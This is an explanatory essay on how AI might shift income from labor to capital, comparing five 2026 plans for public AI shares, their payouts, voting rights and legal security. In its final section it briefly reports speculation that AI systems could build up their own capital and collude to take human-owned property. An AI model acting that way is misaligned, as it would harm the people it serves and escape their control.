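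Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labor in the United States. Their prediction therefore requires AI to change a relationship that has held through decades of measurement. Most technologies would be unlikely to change it, but a machine that can do everything a worker does would, almost by definition.

If income came only from capital, it would be about as unequal as ownership. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public stocks well over 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock at all. The poorer half of the country has about half its wealth in homes, and a house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an economy of robots and data centers.

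In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, but doubts that labor's share would fall to zero. He notes that capital's share approaches 100 percent only if capital keeps growing forever, and people add to it only while that pays. If a $100 chip earns $30 a year and loses $20 of its value, its owner earns a 10 percent return. If faster progress makes chips obsolete sooner and the loss rises to $27, she earns 3 percent and may prefer to spend her money rather than invest it. A shortage of land could also push returns down. Capital's share might then settle at 60 or 70 percent.

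In Restrepo's model, wages stay the same and labor's share shrinks only as computing grows. Albrecht therefore goes too far in also writing that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for people. But both economists agree that well before labor's share reaches zero, someone who owns nothing would depend on a much smaller part of the economy than workers do now.

Labor could also keep a larger share if people went on paying for things because a human made them, which Restrepo doubts. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, suggests that this "relational sector" might stay scarce when machines make everything else.

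### What one person's savings can do

Anyone convinced by this argument might try to buy shares while she still has a wage. That could make her comfortable, but it probably wouldn't improve her position relative to others. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes the reason, from an essay by Rudolf Laine, co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, nobody can get ahead by working. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same rate of return, and the ranking from richest to poorest stays the same.

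Suppose a woman has $50,000, a man has $1 billion, and both earn 20 percent a year for 20 years. She ends up with $1.9 million and he has $38 billion, so he is still 20,000 times as rich. But without a wage, she has to live on her savings. If she spends 4 percent of them each year and he spends almost nothing, she ends up with about $970,000 and he is 39,000 times as rich. She is still far better off than when she started, which is a good reason to save, but she is even less able to outbid him for land, lobbyists or a newspaper.

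Her return may also be lower than his. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today, and ordinary savers can seldom invest in these firms. Anthropic, for example, was already worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, at the offer price and counting all the shares it had promised to employees and others. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) reports that up to 20 percent of the shares on sale were for individual investors. That is about 1 percent of the company. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the offer price was $83, trading opened at $111.50, and the shares closed at $97.17. People who received shares in the offering made 17 percent that day, while people who bought at the opening lost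 13 percent.

Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a significant share of the future to take unusually large risks, though they add that this person will probably go bust. This may be the best strategy for one very ambitious person, but most people who followed it would end up with less than if they had bought an index fund.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that even the rich would keep their position. New industries create new kinds of capital, and much of the gain goes to newcomers, as it did when English landowners lost ground to factory owners. If existing owners capture 99 percent of each round of growth, they hold only half of the economy after 69 rounds, and if they capture half, they hold less than 1 percent after seven. This calculation is simplified, because old wealth does not disappear each time the economy grows, but existing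 owners' share still falls if newcomers keep capturing some of the growth.

Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to stop because AI systems will found the new companies, and somebody will own those systems. Beren expects some AI systems to build up capital of their own. Whether the law lets AI systems own property could therefore matter more to human owners than how well those owners invest.

### Five plans for sharing AI wealth

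An individual can't do much about a distribution of wealth that starts out this unequal, but a government or a large shareholder can. The table compares the main plans of 2026.

| Plan | Who pays | Who owns the shares | Who votes them | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: 5% of six companies | Their shareholders | US government | Not settled | Any of the companies, until it hands over shares; then Congress |
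| Sanders: 50% of major AI companies | Their shareholders | A federal fund | A public commission | Congress or the courts |
| Anthropic: 5% of its own shares | Its shareholders | A company that Anthropic owns | Probably nobody | Anthropic |
| Musk: two SpaceX shares per child | SpaceX's shareholders and Musk | Children with active accounts | Not settled | SpaceX and Musk, until they transfer the shares |
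| Bridgewater: shares bought with an AI tax | AI companies and their customers | Each citizen | Citizens, if the shares carry votes | Congress can end the tax, but would find it harder to take back shares |

Under Altman's plan, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give up a 5 percent stake, which Hill and Menke value at about $800 billion together. It's unclear whether he still supports the plan. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) mentions a newspaper report that Altman privately denied it. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, a person familiar with the matter said in July that Anthropic hadn't discussed government ownership with the administration. Trump told TIME in October that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

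Senator Sanders introduced his bill in June. He argues that AI companies trained their models on what everyone has written and made, so everyone should share in the wealth (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The companies would pay a 50% levy in shares, which Sanders estimates would be worth about $7 trillion, and a commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Opponents would almost certainly sue, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and a court would have to decide whether this levy counts as a taking.

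A more practical objection in Albrecht's article is that investors who expect to lose part of their return build less, which lowers wages as long as people still work with machines. A levy on existing shares can't undo investments that companies have already made, but no Congress can guarantee that the levy won't be repeated. Still, shares have an advantage over a yearly tax on capital. Owners can escape the tax by building abroad, while a public fund that owns half of a company still owns half if the company builds its next data center in another country. Trammell and Patel estimate that an owner who invests only abroad would have twice as much capital there as at home after around a decade at a 5 percent return, or after a year at a 100 percent return.

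Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, a month before the listing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the money could go to nonprofits, to workers affected by AI or directly to "specific populations". On top of the initial 5 percent, the fund could receive another 2 percent of the company's shares for every 50 percent rise in its value. The board can refuse these additions, and the starting value is still secret. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable, the fund's stake would reach 15 percent if each 50 percent step builds on the one before, or 41 percent if each step is half of the starting value. The company has promised to publish the details.

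Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised every American child one of his own shares in SpaceX, which owns the rival AI company xAI. In late November SpaceX pledged a second share per child. The two pledges would be worth about $18 billion if all 70 million eligible children take part, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child*. Together, the children would own about 1 percent of the company.

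The hedge fund Bridgewater has lobbied for a 35 percent "token tax" on AI use. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) reports that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030. The government would use the money to buy AI shares and give them to citizens. Bridgewater's Greg Jensen prefers this to a basic income because politicians would have less control over the payments. The surcharge that Irwin and colleagues proposed would also tax AI use, but governments would keep the money. Critics of Bridgewater's plan point out that buying the shares would also support their price.

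Apparently, none of the plans that need an act of Congress had become law by the end of November 2026. Anthropic's fund depended on a vote by the company's stockholders, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. SpaceX is due to transfer its shares in December, and Musk is due to transfer his in June 2027, when he is first allowed to do so, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who qualifies for Elon Musk’s free SpaceX shares?* (2026).

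Trump Accounts, government-sponsored investment accounts for children, are the only broad scheme already running. They hold a little over $9 billion, or about $130 for each eligible child, and the federal government adds $1,000 for those born from 2025 to 2028. Parents have to claim an account before it becomes active, and the Treasury hasn't said how many have done so. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk promises two SpaceX shares for every US child* notes that SpaceX has committed shares only to accounts that were active when it made the announcement. Parents who claimed an account in time may therefore have gained more for their child than they would have by writing to Congress.

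Musk and Anthropic's founders have far more influence over these plans than any such parent. Musk decided by himself to give away roughly $9 billion, and he could still change his mind. Nobody forced him or Anthropic to offer anything, but his company and Anthropic both operate in a country where most voters distrust AI, and each had a reason to look more generous than the other. The public therefore has some influence while the companies still care about its opinion.

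### What the payouts would be worth

A fund can last indefinitely if it pays out less than it earns. Norway limits withdrawals from its fund to about 3 percent a year, and the table below uses a slightly higher 4 percent. It divides each sum among 340 million Americans, except for Musk's, which goes to children only. The last column shows how much the shares would have to rise for each recipient's payout to reach $60,000 a year, roughly what a typical full-time American worker earns.

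| Plan | Value | Per person | Yearly payout | Rise needed to replace the wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | $18 billion | $254 | $10 | 5,900 times |
| Anthropic | $75 billion | $220 | $9 | 6,800 times |
| Bridgewater | $600 billion | $1,760 | $71 | 850 times |
| Altman | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 | 640 times |
| Sanders | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 | 73 times |

Anthropic has not promised to divide its fund equally among Americans, and the Bridgewater row uses $600 billion as the total raised by 2030. But no plausible correction would make any of these payouts enough to live on. A family of four would get about $3,300 a year from Sanders's fund, enough for a few months of groceries. Suppose the shares returned 10 percent a year, the historical average for US stocks, and each fund paid out 4 percent of its value and reinvested the rest. The yearly payout per person would take 74 years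 to reach $60,000 under Sanders's plan and 111 under Altman's, and wages and prices would also have risen by then.

Altman's fund could pay more at first because he means it to run out. Hill and Menke calculate that if the government sold a tenth of the shares every year while the rest grew by 10 percent, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade. Each American would get about $260 in the first year and $610 in the tenth, and nothing after that. They want a permanent fund instead, which is the better design if the loss of wages is permanent.

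These calculations use today's share prices, but the plans are meant for a future in which AI companies have taken over much of the income that now goes to workers. Their shares would be worth far more then, so a public stake would work like insurance, paying the most when people had lost the most. Even so, the payout would have to grow 73-fold to reach $60,000 a year for every American. To pay that from a half share, the companies would have to distribute about $41 trillion a year to all their owners, which is more than the entire US economy produces today. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital income in 2030 is only 81 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If the payout from Sanders's fund rose by the same percentage, it would reach about $1,490.

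The insurance could also fail to pay if competition moved AI's profits to customers or to the owners of chips, land and energy, or if new companies replaced the ones in the fund. Norway's fund reduces this risk by owning small stakes in thousands of companies, but a fund meant to control the leading AI companies has to concentrate its holdings in those few. Current share prices also depend on profits that don't yet exist. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Paying out 4 percent of its full value would cost $60 billion a year.

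All five plans are for Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones mainly by putting their people to work with better equipment. Trammell and Patel expect the catching up to stop once labor is no longer scarce, and few of these countries own much AI. A laid-off translator in Nairobi would get nothing from these funds and would have to rely on other governments finding something to tax.

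### Income without control

A share usually gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote, but many technology companies separate the two. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to protect the company's public mission, holds a single "Class T" share that elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal points out that the public can't outvote either the founders or the trust. Someone who bought every share on the market would have a claim on most of the profits but would still lose any vote that the founders opposed.

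This greatly weakens the public plans unless they also change the voting rules. If the ordinary shares split the other 49.9 percent evenly, Altman's 5 percent stake would carry about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's votes, and half of the ordinary shares would carry about 25 percent. Anthropic's own fund would probably have no votes, because it belongs to Anthropic and the law in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, generally prevents a company from voting shares in itself. Congress could require shares with extra votes, which seems to be what Sanders has in mind, but the founders would lose control, and they would fight that harder than a loss of money.

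Pooled funds also give savers income without control. SAN reported in December 2025 that Trump Accounts could hold only funds that track a US stock index, so it isn't clear how they will hold individual SpaceX shares. The manager of an index fund normally votes its shares, so a parent with $1,000 in such an account has a small claim on hundreds of companies but practically no say in how they are run, and may not know which companies they are.

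Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that public ownership should give people a say in how AI changes their work and public debate. So far, public ownership has mostly given the government an investment. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel without a seat on the board. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, a gain of roughly $100 per American, but the public had received no payments and no vote.

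Cameron thinks Sanders's fund can't both pay families 5 percent a year and keep half the votes in each company. Technology companies pay very small dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, and it would lose votes with each sale. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent after one year and to 30 percent after ten. The conflict is real, but Cameron overstates it. Companies such as Google's parent and Meta spend heavily on buying back their own shares. If the fund sold to them in proportion to its holding, it would receive cash and still own half. It could also use its half of the votes to insist on a dividend. Either way, the company would have less to spend on research, though voters who want slower AI might not mind.

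The Class T share shows that somebody can choose most of a company's directors without owning much of it. In 2025 the federal government received a single "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in each AI company would give the government more influence than 5 percent of the stock. But the president would exercise that influence, and people who don't trust him with it might reasonably prefer the money from the stock.

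Even a majority of votes may not be enough to control a company. Beren notes that investors know much less about a business than its managers do, and that the gap would widen if AI systems ran it. OpenAI's board had full legal control in November 2023 and still couldn't keep Altman out, because the staff threatened to leave. If AI did the staff's work, that threat would disappear. The board's legal power might then become more effective, and it would matter a great deal who sat on the board.

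A government that owns AI shares may also become less willing to regulate the companies. Zuckerman suggests that this is one reason the companies like the idea. At 4 percent, Sanders's fund would bring in about $280 billion a year, or roughly 5 percent of what the federal government now collects. That much revenue could make senators hesitate to vote for a rule that would halve the share price. A fund large enough to replace wages would bring in several times all current federal revenue. The United States would then be a rentier state, funded mostly by AI as some governments are by oil.

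### How safe the shares would be

Shareholders need a state that will enforce their claims. Zvi's *Dos Capital* collects reactions from people who think this is the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's scenario. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on legal ownership against superintelligent machines to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and showing it to the sea. Zvi adds that once people without capital have no leverage, anything they receive is charity. The essay *keeping capital is the challenge*, about saving for such a future, warns that people could lose control of their investments completely.

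The usual reply is that powerful owners, who have the most to lose, will pay for the courts, lawyers and politicians that keep ownership secure, and that everyone else benefits from the same laws. Some writers would also let AI systems own property, so that they too have a stake in the legal system. Zvi answers that AI systems could agree to respect one another's property while taking what humans own.

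Two historical cases partly support this reply. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid the slave owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly budget, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many of the owners and their allies sat in Parliament, and they secured this compensation. In 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, gave tens of thousands of residents of South Asian descent 90 days to leave, and much of their property went to soldiers and supporters. They had a great deal to lose, and the country needed them because they ran a large part of its commerce, but their wealth hadn't given them the political influence that protected the slave owners.

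Small shareholders would be safest if they held the same kind of shares as large ones. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock, so a law that cancelled ordinary shares would have powerful opponents. A separate public fund would lack that protection, because Congress could take its money without touching anyone else's. This is a good argument for Bridgewater's idea of giving shares directly to citizens. Alaska's yearly dividend, which comes from a public fund, was easier to cut, and one governor halved it with a veto.

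But people who own shares directly can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, often because they needed cash, and within a few years managers and a small number of investors controlled most of the valuable companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that a future government may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, since anyone who spent it all could never earn it back. That would protect people from hunger, but it would also return some control over their money to politicians.

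Trammell and Patel don't think people need jobs to stay powerful. They argue that power can also come from the ability to do damage, and that societies could deliberately preserve enough of that ability among ordinary people, much as office workers go to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. The laborers who burned haystacks in 1830 had this kind of power. Jan Kulveit, whose objections Zvi endorses, expects people's share of useful force to fall toward zero along with their share of capital. If police and soldiers are machines, he is probably right, and shareholders without work would have to rely on whoever commands those machines.
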